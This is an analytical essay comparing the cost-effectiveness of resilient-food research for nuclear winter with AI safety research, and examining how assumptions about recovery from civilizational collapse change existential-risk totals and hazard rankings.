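| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |
| Potential saved per $1 million | 0.019% | 0.013% |

A cheaper programme that stays useful for much longer largely offsets Sandberg's lower loss estimate. The model also includes small deductions, such as one for the chance that a backup food plan would make governments less afraid of nuclear war.

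Both versions also include the benefit of resilient foods in milder disasters that suddenly remove about a tenth of the world's food, such as a regional nuclear war or a large eruption. In the survey version, these disasters happen in 3% of years and each reduces humanity's potential by 13%, which adds 0.029% per $1 million, more than nuclear war does. Sandberg put the loss from such a shortfall at 0.03%, so these disasters add little to his version.

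The model combines two estimates of the chance that AI ruins humanity's future. One takes 16% as the total existential risk over a century and assigns about a quarter to AI, or roughly 4%. The other puts the AI risk at 8% directly. Weighting the first estimate twice as heavily gives about 5.4%, about half of Ord's figure. The model treats the whole loss as permanent, on the view that an AI catastrophe would probably either kill everyone or destroy humanity's potential beyond recovery.

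The model then assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. One extra researcher therefore prevents 0.006% of them on average. The model multiplies this by 1.4, because earlier researchers achieve more than later ones, and by 2.3, because each recruit brings in others. A career costs $6 million. Combining all the figures gives about 0.00017% of humanity's potential per $1 million, roughly a hundredth of the nuclear war figures in the table.

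The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that doubling the effort on AI safety would prevent 3% of AI catastrophes. The paper gives a range of 0.1% to 10% for this figure, and someone who thinks it is 30% should divide every advantage of food research by ten. Views about recovery from nuclear war do not affect it.

### The published results

Denkenberger and colleagues assume that each doubling of the money spent achieves about as much as the last. Since less than $1 million had gone into resilient foods, the next dollar would do far more good than the 100 millionth. The table gives the average cost-effectiveness of food research divided by that of AI safety research, followed by the confidence that food research is more cost-effective.

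| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average over $100 million | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

These ratios are much lower than the simple products above would suggest. Ratios of 10 and 20 require the AI runs to average roughly 0.0013–0.0024% per $1 million, but 95% of them fall below 0.001%, so the average must be far higher than the typical run. This is likely because the model divides by the number of AI safety researchers, which is sometimes sampled close to zero, making one more researcher look enormously valuable. The published ratios are therefore fairly generous to AI safety.

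To test the result, the authors moved inputs to the ends of their ranges until AI safety research came out ahead for the next dollar. The survey version reversed only after they changed three inputs together: the chance of war, the loss from a food shortfall and the share of the nuclear loss that the programme averts. Sandberg's version reversed only after they also raised the cost and shortened the useful life, five changes in all. They concluded that the case for funding food research was robust within the model's assumptions.

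They never lowered the loss from nuclear war. This matters less than it might seem, because the model multiplies the loss by the chance of war. Cutting the yearly chance from 0.6% to 0.0048%, as they did in the survey version, has the same effect on the nuclear part as cutting the loss from 42% to about 0.3%. But the test doesn't cover the view that both the chance and the loss are low. Moving the loss to the low end of its range also wouldn't have represented the most optimistic views of recovery, because the range stops at 1% in the survey version and at 5% in Sandberg's. Ord's 2% falls within only the survey version's range, and the 0.1% implied by 80,000 Hours falls within neither.

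### Setting the loss to 2% and 0.1%

The published ratios fall in proportion to the loss. The next table lowers the loss from nuclear war and reduces the loss from food shortfalls by the same factor. Leaving the loss from shortfalls at 13% would imply that losing a tenth of the harvest is worse for humanity than an all-out nuclear war.

| Version | Loss from nuclear war | Next dollar | Average over $100 million | 100 millionth dollar |
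|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 42% (published) | 400 | 20 | 6 |
| Survey | 2% | 19 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Survey | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sandberg | 7% (published) | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Sandberg | 2% | 29 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Sandberg | 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

At an assumed loss of 2%, food research is still a much better use of the next dollar than AI safety research, but the case for spending the full $100 million on it disappears in the survey version and is much weaker in Sandberg's. At 0.1%, the two are about equally good uses of the next dollar, and AI safety research is the better use of every dollar after that. The programme as a whole breaks even at a loss of about 2.1% in the survey version and 0.7% in Sandberg's, so the ordinary range of disagreement about nuclear war is enough to reverse the paper's main recommendation.

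Food research compares better with AI safety research in the typical run than on average. In Sandberg's version, setting the loss to 0.1% lowers the range for food research to about 0.00004–0.001% per $1 million, compared with 0.000002–0.001% for AI safety, but the middle of the food range is still about five times higher. A donor who wants to back the likelier winner might therefore choose food research even at 0.1%, while a donor who maximizes the expected benefit would choose AI safety. The better choice depends on whether the few runs in which AI safety research does extraordinarily well reflect a real possibility or are an artefact of dividing by a very small number. I would not put much weight on those runs, but confidence that food research is better would still be far below 99% at a loss of 0.1%.

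Ord's other estimates also weaken the case for food research. The model's yearly chances of war imply about a 40% chance over a century, even though they fall as peaceful years pass, while Ord puts the chance of full-scale war at 5%. With Ord's chance of war and a 2% loss, the next dollar spent on food research in Sandberg's version does about three times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. Using Ord's 10% for AI risk as well lowers that to about one and a half times. With the 80,000 Hours figures of a 10% chance of war and a 0.1% loss, AI safety research is more than three times as good from the first dollar.

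### What counts as lost potential

These substitutions treat the loss of potential as the permanent share f, but the loss is broader. The survey listed extinction and the loss of industry or cities without recovery, but also worse human values that make later catastrophes more likely, and bad values that end up in advanced AI. An earlier version of the model counted only collapse without recovery. A later version added the other routes because a war could damage the future even if civilization recovered.

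It is reasonable to count harms such as a higher chance of permanent dictatorship, so someone can accept a very low f and still reject the bottom rows of the table. If a war permanently ruins humanity's prospects in 0.1% of cases, and also raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, the total loss is 1.1%. In Sandberg's version, food research is then about 16 times better than AI safety research for the next dollar and 1.6 times better over the whole programme. It is less clear that food would avert this kind of loss as well as it averts collapse. Feeding people should prevent much of the desperation that gives rise to warlords, but it would not stop the war from changing which countries lead the world.

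The survey's numbers are hard to believe even on the broad definition. A 40% chance of war and a 42% loss give an expected loss of about 17% of humanity's potential this century from one kind of nuclear war, yet the AI side of the same model puts existential risk from all causes at 16%. The same calculation gives about 3% in Sandberg's version, which is high compared with Ord's 0.1% but leaves room for other hazards within that 16%.

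The estimates for food shortfalls are even harder to accept. If shortfalls happen in 3% of years and each destroys 13% of humanity's potential, they would destroy about a third of it in a century. One of the survey's examples was the eruption that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, which humanity survived before industrializing most of the world. A food crisis today might start a nuclear war, which was impossible in 1816. But if shortfalls do their damage by causing nuclear wars, and each war destroys 42% of humanity's potential, almost a third of shortfalls would have to cause one to produce an average loss of 13%.

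### Losing industry instead of sunlight

The same four authors had already made a similar comparison for disasters that cut off electricity. In *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) consider extreme solar storms, cyberattacks, pandemics that keep too many people away from work, and high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse can wreck a power grid. Without electricity, most industry stops, which cuts off the supply of fertilizer and fuel for farming.

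Their proposed programme costs $30–50 million. It includes ten shortwave radio stations that can reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers with backup power, which would put about 80% of the world's people within a day's journey of a working radio. The stations would first broadcast that there was a plan, then give instructions for making water safe, hitching an animal to a car and making farm tools from scrap. The authors would also test these instructions on people with no training.

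The 2021 paper used a poll from a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, whereas the nuclear war figures in the 2022 paper came from the eight researchers. After a presentation, the audience chose among four ranges for the loss of potential if industry failed worldwide: below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and 10–100%. Denkenberger and colleagues replaced each answer with a single value near the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. Half the audience chose the top range, and their answers were all counted as 30%, whether they meant 12% or 95%. The audience's average was 16%, and Sandberg's own average was 7%.

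The poll is closer to a direct estimate of non-recovery than most of the numbers in this field. The disaster destroys industrial civilization by definition, and the authors think it unlikely to kill everyone directly, so nearly all the loss must come from survivors who fail to rebuild or who rebuild something worse. The average of 16% is not far from Ord's working assumption of 10%. But the respondents were conference-goers who had just heard a talk about the danger, and they had no more evidence about recovery than anyone else.

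The poll version gives 88% confidence that the last dollar of the programme beats AI safety research, and Sandberg's gives 50%. For the next dollar, both give about 99%. Reversing the poll version's result took pessimistic values for seven inputs, and reversing Sandberg's took four. In Sandberg's version, food and radio planning beats AI safety research in 76% of runs over the whole programme, but its average benefit per dollar is only a fifth of that of AI safety research.

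Lowering the assumed loss affects the two versions of the comparison differently. In the poll version, the next dollar spent on resilient foods is 5,000 times as cost-effective as one spent on AI safety research, and still about 30 times as cost-effective with a loss of 0.1%. In Sandberg's version, the ratio starts at only 20 and falls to about six with a loss of 2%. At 0.1%, AI safety research is more cost-effective. Much of the gap between the versions comes from other inputs, such as how much the programme would help, which the conference audience put at 40% and Sandberg at 3%.

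### The Unjournal evaluations

In 2023 The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews and ratings of research, released three evaluations of the 2022 paper. Anca Hanea, who studies how to combine expert judgements, gave it 80 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65 and disclosed a friendship with Sandberg. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it 40. Bates praised the paper's ambition and importance but thought it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone.

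Bates's most damaging criticism is that two of the eight survey replies came from people who co-wrote the paper. Bates suggested rerunning the model without them and without anyone else linked to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the organization that works on resilient foods and ran the survey. The paper itself says that four of the replies came from people affiliated with ALLFED, who would probably overestimate both the harm of nuclear war and the benefit of the foods. Half of the answers behind the 42% therefore came from people with a stake in a high number. Janzwood was less concerned, because the people who know most about a neglected subject usually work on it.

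Bates also described Sandberg's version as another survey with a single respondent, and doubted that agreement between the two versions was much evidence, since the same team produced both. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023), Denkenberger and colleagues said that Sandberg had not seen the survey inputs before choosing his own. They accepted that in such a small field, a few early and much-cited works, such as the 2008 Oxford survey, could have influenced everyone's numbers.

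Another objection affects the recomputed table. Bates took the programme to be an attempt to invent a food, which either succeeds or fails, so that the money achieves nothing until the last dollar is spent. If so, the "next dollar" column is meaningless, and it is the only column in which food research wins in both versions at a loss of 2%. The reply to Bates was that the work has stages, and that early research is cheap and makes the later stages more likely to succeed. It does seem that finding out which foods are worth developing costs little and helps a lot. But a plan that no government has adopted and a process that no factory has tried might not feed many people, so the true value of the next dollar is probably well below the published 100 to 400 times.

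Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the harm of a full-scale nuclear war, partly because the plan seemed to assume that supply chains would survive. The authors agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate. Bates also objected that future benefits were not discounted. Discounting matters a great deal for whether either cause is worth funding, but less for the comparison between them, because it reduces the estimated long-term benefits of both.

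Bates would have preferred to compare each cause with doing nothing, since a poor case for AI safety can make a mediocre case for food research look strong. The authors replied that they chose AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and that they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods without taking any from AI safety.

Hanea asked whether the two halves of the model were independent. The authors agreed that they were not, and mentioned that a war might destroy chip factories or push armies towards autonomous weapons. The paper also accepts that the arrival of AI that can do everything people can would end the food programme's usefulness early, either by ending humanity or by providing better technology for surviving a famine. Sandberg nevertheless assumed the programme would be useful for 75 years. If such AI arrives in 2033, the median guess of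 the AI safety leaders surveyed in early 2026, a programme that began now would have seven useful years, and Sandberg's average advantage would shrink from tenfold to about one. A newly hired AI safety researcher would also have only seven years to work, which would offset some of that loss.

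## What happens to the totals and the ranking when one value is applied to every case

The published estimates make very different assumptions about recovery. Ord's working assumption is a 10% chance that survivors of a collapse fail to rebuild. 80,000 Hours puts that chance near zero, and the organisers of the 2022 tournament never asked about it. Applying the same value of n to all of them shows how much each total depends on the recovery assumption, and whether AI still ranks first.

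### Which values to try

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill puts the chance of recovering from a collapse at about 95% if survivors can still get coal and about 90% if they can't, so n is 5–10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* goes through his reasons, including the modern seeds and knowledge that survivors would inherit and the speed of past recoveries. Hiroshima had a tram line running three days after the bomb, and 30% of its homes had power within two weeks. But Hiroshima is weak evidence about a worldwide collapse, because most of Japan was still there to help.

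MacAskill's main worry is coal. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and machine shops used steam engines to build better steam engines, so coal mining, ironmaking and steam engines improved together. Brazil's steel industry runs on charcoal, but it isn't clear that people without coal could develop efficient engines. The coal left near the surface might be enough for one more industrial revolution.

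Rodriguez studied the narrower question of whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. Rodriguez thinks this is exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity dies but the climate and infrastructure are undamaged, very unlikely if 90% die in something like a nuclear winter, and still fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people. In Rodriguez's view, extinction becomes more likely than not only somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% dead, when between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

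The argument depends on survivors being scattered. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it is 45%, but it is hard to believe that groups that large would nearly always die out. The calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that any correlation would make extinction more likely.

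Survivors might also live on for thousands of years without ever rebuilding. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez guessed that regaining today's technology would take between 100 and 33,000 years. Comparing this with a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, Rodriguez estimated the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%, so n is at most about 3%. Rodriguez now labels the draft outdated and thinks failure to recover is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

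The draft's assumptions can also produce a higher number. Rodriguez's most pessimistic historical assumption is that an industrial revolution takes an average of 90,000 years to follow the start of farming. With that average wait and no help from books or scrap metal, survivors would die out before industrializing about 9% of the time. At Ord's upper limit for natural extinction, one in 2,000 per century, they would do so 31% of the time. So n can reach MacAskill's 10%, or three times that, without any unusual danger after the collapse.

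In the comments on Rockwell (2023), in *Nuclear safety/security*, Nathan Young considered an even worse starting point, with only 1,000 to 10,000 survivors. Young thought the long-term future would still have a 60–90% chance of being fine, which makes n 10–40%. Matt Lerner objected that people often make this claim without defending it, and that losing 99.9999% of a species looks like a serious extinction risk. Denkenberger added that so few people might need 100,000 years to recover their numbers, while very large volcanic eruptions happen roughly every 30,000 years. Denkenberger assumed that survivors don't go back to farming, while Rodriguez, who estimated a much shorter 1,200 years, assumed that they do.

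Most of these opinions fall between 1% and 40%. The tables below go up to 90%, the most pessimistic opinion that Ord reported. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that very few people have studied recovery seriously. The range therefore reflects only a few people's judgements and could easily exclude the true probability.

### The totals

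Ord's total of one in six implies an 83.3% chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. That figure includes a 99.9% chance of avoiding one from nuclear war. If f for nuclear war rises from 2% to 50%, the 99.9% falls to 97.5%, because half of a 5% chance of full-scale war is 2.5%. The overall chance becomes 83.3% × 97.5% / 99.9%, or 81.3%, and the total risk rises from 16.7% to 18.7%. If humanity could never recover from a full-scale war, the total would be 20.8%.

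Assuming an f of 50% is also much more pessimistic than assuming an n of 50%. Under the working assumption Ord gave in a comment on Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), an n of 50% gives an f of only 6% for nuclear war.

The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction a 1% chance and any catastrophe a 9.05% chance, which leaves 8.05% for catastrophes with survivors. If n is the assumed probability of non-recovery, their total is 1% + n × 8.05%. The experts' total is 6% + n × 14%. The 2008 survey has no figure for all catastrophes together, so its column combines the five hazards listed earlier by multiplying the chances of surviving each.

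| Non-recovery probability n | Ord, with n varied for nuclear war only | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 | Five hazards from the 2008 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 16.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| 5% | 16.6% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 13.7% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 5.0% | 13.0% | 23.9% |
| 90% | 17.0% | 8.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

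The superforecasters' total is the most sensitive to n because they forecast about eight recoverable catastrophes for every extinction, so their total doubles once n reaches about 12%. The experts expected only a little over two for every extinction, so theirs doubles at about 43%. The 2008 total doubles at about 55%. Forecasters who are more optimistic about avoiding extinction therefore have totals that are more sensitive to n, as long as they still expect catastrophes. MacAskill's 10% would nearly double the superforecasters' total but add less than a quarter to the experts'.

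The 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report is even more sensitive to this assumption. Its figures for nuclear war, pandemics and synthetic biology add up to an 11% chance of crossing the threshold for a possible collapse, but only a 0.015% chance of an infinite impact. Assuming a 10% chance of non-recovery for all three would raise the 0.015% to 1.1%, more than 70 times as high. If AI adds 1%, which is within the report's range of 0–10%, the same assumption raises the total from about 1.0% to 2.1%.

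Ord's column changes so little partly because n varies for only one hazard. In the comment on Todd's post, Ord said the working assumption covered "many risks" and gave nuclear war and volcanic eruptions as examples. He did not say whether it covered engineered pandemics, whose risk he puts at one in 30. If it did, half of that risk would be extinction, and the other half would come from a 16.7% chance of collapse followed by a 10% chance of non-recovery. Raising n to 50% would then increase the risk from engineered pandemics from 3.3% to 10%, the same as AI, and Ord's total to 22.6%.

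A one in six chance that an engineered pandemic collapses civilization this century is hard to believe, and Ord may well have thought about pandemics differently. How stable his total is therefore depends on how he arrived at his pandemic estimate, which he has not broken down.

### When another hazard overtakes AI

If n is the assumed probability of non-recovery, the superforecasters' medians imply that nuclear war contributes 0.074% + n × 3.926% to existential risk, and AI contributes 0.38% + n × 1.75%. The two contributions are equal when n is 0.306 / 2.176, or about 14%. If n applies only to nuclear war and AI stays at 0.38%, they are equal when n is 0.306 / 3.926, or about 8%.

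| Estimates | AI: extinction, catastrophe | Nuclear war: extinction, catastrophe | Break-even n for both | Break-even n for nuclear war alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38%, 2.13% | 0.074%, 4% | 14% | 8% |
| Specialists in each hazard, 2022 | 3%, 12% | 0.55%, 8% | None | 33% |
| Survey respondents, 2008 | 5%, 5% | 1%, 10% | 44% | 44% |
| Ord | 10%, 10% | 0.05%, 5% | None | None |

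Neither of the last two columns is quite right for the superforecasters. Keeping AI at 0.38% treats every AI catastrophe with survivors as harmless in the long run, while applying the same n to both hazards treats AI takeovers as no harder to recover from than wars. If half of the AI catastrophes with survivors were lasting takeovers, AI risk would be 1.26% at n = 0, and nuclear war would overtake it only when n reached about 39%. The superforecasters' ranking of AI above nuclear war is therefore much harder to reverse for someone who thinks AI disasters would usually be takeovers.

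Changing n can reverse the ranking of nuclear war and AI only if AI is ahead when just extinction counts (n = 0%) and behind when every catastrophe counts (n = 100%). The specialists put AI ahead in both cases, so no value of n reverses their ranking. If the AI figure describes a permanent takeover, it does not change with n, so the recovery assumption can decide the ranking only where that figure is below the other hazard's catastrophe probability. In Ord's estimates, nuclear war has a 5% probability of catastrophe and the AI figure is 10%, so nuclear war ranks below AI at every value of n.

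In Denkenberger and colleagues' paper on resilient foods, the ranking of nuclear war and AI depends on the loss assumed to follow a war. With a 40% chance of nuclear war over a century and an AI figure of 5.4%, the two risks are equal when that loss is about 14%. The survey version's 42% puts nuclear war well ahead of AI, while Sandberg's 7% puts AI ahead.

Most newer estimates rank AI above nuclear war whatever the value of n. If AI accounts for even half of the 25% that the AI safety leaders gave for all causes, it exceeds every estimate of catastrophic nuclear war above except the 40%. The ranking is less clear in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. The experts' 10% for an AI catastrophe with rapid progress is higher than the nuclear specialists' 8% for a nuclear one. But their 2% with slow progress implies an extinction risk of only about 0.5%, slightly less than nuclear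 war's 0.55% even at n = 0%, and AI falls further behind as n rises. So the speed of AI progress can affect the ranking more than any reasonable change in n.

The hazards ranked below AI change places more easily. The tournament's specialists thought extinction by an engineered pathogen nearly twice as likely as extinction by nuclear war, but thought a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely as one caused by an engineered pathogen. Nuclear war overtakes engineered pathogens at an n of about 10%, which matches Ord's figure and MacAskill's more pessimistic one. On the superforecasters' numbers, natural pathogens overtake engineered ones at about 4%. The gaps between these hazards are small enough that slightly different medians would move both break-even values a lot.

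### Most catastrophes are not collapses

MacAskill's 5–10% applies to people whose civilization has collapsed. A catastrophe in the tournament only has to kill more than a tenth of humanity, and civilization might survive many of these. Rodriguez doubts that food, water and power systems would stop everywhere even if half of the world's people died, as long as nothing else was damaged. Dartnell and several academics at Princeton, however, think a worldwide collapse is likely at or below that death toll, because modern supply chains are efficient but fragile. An expert told Rodriguez that some researchers expect the economy to fail once 40% of people are dead or not working, but Rodriguez found no written source for this.

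So n has to include the chance of a collapse for the tournament, as it does for Ord's full-scale war. If one catastrophe in five causes a collapse, MacAskill's 10% becomes 2%, and the superforecasters' total is about 1.2% instead of 1.8%. Survivors would then have to fail to recover from 70% of collapses for n to reach 14%, the point at which nuclear war overtakes AI. If only one catastrophe in ten causes a collapse, as Ord assumes for full-scale wars, n can't exceed 10%, and AI stays ahead even if survivors never recover. This is probably the best reason to think that the superforecasters' ranking would hold under different assumptions about recovery.

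Severity also matters among collapses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of catastrophes kill between a tenth and half of humanity and have an n of 0.1%. Another 9% kill between half and 99% and have an n of 5%, and the deadliest 1% have an n of 40%. The average n is 0.94%, and the deadliest 1% contribute over two-fifths of it. An estimator who applied the typical catastrophe's n to all of them would get 0.1% and miss nearly nine-tenths of the risk.

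The cause of the collapse also matters. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that nuclear war may be substantially worse than a pandemic of similar size because it destroys materials that survivors could have used. A pandemic leaves machines, buildings and metal in place. If n after an engineered pandemic is only half of n after a war, the specialists' break-even between the two hazards falls from about 10% to about 8%. Warming does its damage through the climate instead, which is why Rodriguez became more pessimistic, so using the same n for every hazard probably understates the risk from climate change the most.

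Correlation between hazards is easier to account for. The 2022 totals already allow for it, because people forecast all causes together. The 2008 column assumes that hazards are independent, which gives a total of 23.9% at n = 50%, from five contributions of 2.5% to 7.5%. The total would be 7.5% if the hazards overlapped as much as possible, and 26.5% if they never overlapped.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives an example of how badly the assumption of independence can fail. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Silver later acknowledged that the reasoning was wrong. A candidate who gets through one stage is probably strong enough to get through the next, so the chances don't simply multiply. Collapse followed by failure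 to rebuild is also a chain of steps, and whatever makes a war bad enough to cause the first probably makes the second likelier.

### Collapsing more than once

A civilization that recovers could collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats recovery as one step on a longer path that ends when humanity settles other star systems. It models the chances of moving between stages such as bare survival, pre-industrial life, industry and a "time of perils", when people can build weapons that might destroy civilization. In the simplest version of the model, these chances are the same for every rebuilt civilization.

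Under that assumption, a single n works. If humanity's chance of eventually reaching safety is S today, and a rebuilt civilization would also have a chance of S, then a collapse lowers the chance to (1 − n) × S, so the proportion lost is n however many collapses are still to come.

Problems arise if later civilizations do worse. They may find less coal, and phosphorus reserves for fertiliser might run out by the second or third rebuilding. They might also take longer to get through the dangerous period. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* models that period with a roughly constant yearly risk, so the effect of a delay can be calculated. If the risk were 0.2% a year, a figure invented for illustration, a civilization that needs 100 years to reach safety would have an 82% chance of avoiding another collapse before then, and one that needs 300 years would have a 55% chance.

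Suppose today's civilization needs 100 years to reach safety, every later one needs 300, and n is always 10%. Leaving aside extinction and AI, a collapse then removes 14% of humanity's chance of reaching safety, not much more than the 10% from n alone. If n is 10% after the first collapse but 50% after each later one, the loss rises to 32%. So repeated collapses matter a great deal if recovery becomes much harder after the first one, and fairly little otherwise.

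Ord told a reader named Arepo, in the discussion under Todd's post, that he thought civilization would re-emerge more easily and quickly the second time. Arepo replied that survivors need to get further than the previous civilization did, and old blueprints can't take them past that point. He added that some blueprints wouldn't work, since computers would need a different design in a world without cheap plastics, and that each rebuilding uses up scrap that the next one will need. Arepo seems right about the third or fourth rebuilding, but Ord's view looks stronger for the first, when the libraries and most of the metal are still there.

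### Averaging over disagreement

Nobody knows n, so a careful estimator has to combine several possible values. Suppose someone gives 90% probability to the most optimistic opinion Ord reported, an n of 0.1%, and 10% to the most pessimistic, an n of 90%. Their average is 9.1%, about 90 times the value they think is probably right, and nearly all of it comes from the pessimistic opinion.

Applying the average n to every hazard gives the correct total, because a catastrophe's expected contribution is proportional to the average n. On the superforecasters' numbers, the total is 1.7% for a person whose average n is 9.1%. The average is less helpful for ranking hazards. It keeps AI ahead of nuclear war if the same n applies to both, but the person should also believe there is a 10% chance that nuclear war is far ahead.

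The method lets whoever proposes the highest number have a large effect on the result. titotal gives the example of a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to give Yellowstone less than a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Ed has mistaken his ignorance about the event for a reason to think it fairly likely. A person who assigns a 10% probability to an n of 90% just to seem modest makes the same mistake.

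Geologists can estimate the rate of eruptions from past eruptions, but there is no record of worldwide collapses to show that non-recovery is rare. The most pessimistic opinion deserves some weight, for reasons such as coal, climate and the single industrial revolution, but how much is a matter of judgement. If its weight is 1% instead of 10%, the average n falls to 1%.

Averaging c and n separately can also understate the risk, because people who think a catastrophe is more likely may think recovery is less likely. Suppose one expert puts c at 10% and n at 50%, and an equally credible expert puts both at 2%. Multiplying their average c of 6% by their average n of 26% gives a risk of 1.6%. Averaging the risks that each expert's estimates imply, 5% and 0.04%, gives 2.5%. Using the same n for every hazard also means that an error in n shifts every hazard's contribution in the same direction,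 so the errors don't cancel out.

*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) proposed a formal model that would separate types of collapse and types of recovery. A commenter, Michael Wiebe, expected the results to depend almost entirely on the assumptions and to have enormous margins of error. MichaelA accepted that this might be true of the estimates, but thought that even rough answers from about five experts would show which assumptions they disagreed about most. That seems a realistic aim, and the break-even values above are a crude version of it.

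### Whether the ranking should decide priorities

In a chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield argues that researchers concentrate too much on hazards that could directly cause extinction. If there is a substantial chance that a collapse would destroy humanity's long-term potential, Belfield writes, "this should change one's view of catastrophic risks". A participant in the discussion Rockwell started quoted this to challenge Young, who had given nuclear war less weight than engineered pandemics because nuclear war seemed very unlikely to kill everyone.

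Belfield's argument does not depend on a high n. In a comment on A Happier World's video script summarising MacAskill's chapter on collapse, Belfield calls both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though impossible to rule out. Like MacAskill on nuclear war, Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a rebuilt world, and n does not include harm of that kind.

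With Ord's numbers, raising f never puts nuclear war above AI, but it changes how the two compare as places to spend money. At an f of 2%, the risk from AI is 100 times as large as the risk from nuclear war, so a dollar spent on nuclear war has to remove 100 times as large a fraction of its hazard as a dollar spent on AI to do equal good. That multiple falls to 20 at an f of 10% and to four at 50%. Belfield's conclusion therefore holds even where the ranking stays the same.

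Whether nuclear work can have that advantage depends on how tractable and how neglected it is. The case that it is neglected is fairly good. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, adjusted for quality, but that philanthropists provide only around $30 million of it. Todd gave the same philanthropic figure in 2024 and said that almost none of it came from effective altruists. He still leaned towards thinking that AI safety and engineered pandemics were more pressing.

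Tractability is the harder part. Jackson Wagner, replying to Rockwell, pointed out that presidents and armed forces make most of the decisions about nuclear weapons, and that outsiders have very little influence on those in Russia and China. It is also unclear which policies help. Some experts worry that scrapping American land-based missiles could increase the damage from a war, because an enemy would otherwise have to use warheads to destroy them. AI safety researchers, by contrast, can talk directly to the people who build AI systems. David Manheim added that experts think little can be done except at the margin, but another commenter replied that funders who had recently looked into the field thought many good projects lacked funding.

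Preparing for the aftermath avoids some of these difficulties, since stockpiling seaweed cultures doesn't require persuading military leaders. Denkenberger argued in the same discussion that work on surviving a nuclear winter is more neglected than AI safety, even if the nuclear field as a whole is less neglected. A common value for recovery matters much more here than in Ord's ranking. In the survey version of the resilient foods model, raising the loss from nuclear war from 1% to 10% moves the whole food programme from about half as cost-effective as AI safety research to about five times as cost-effective.
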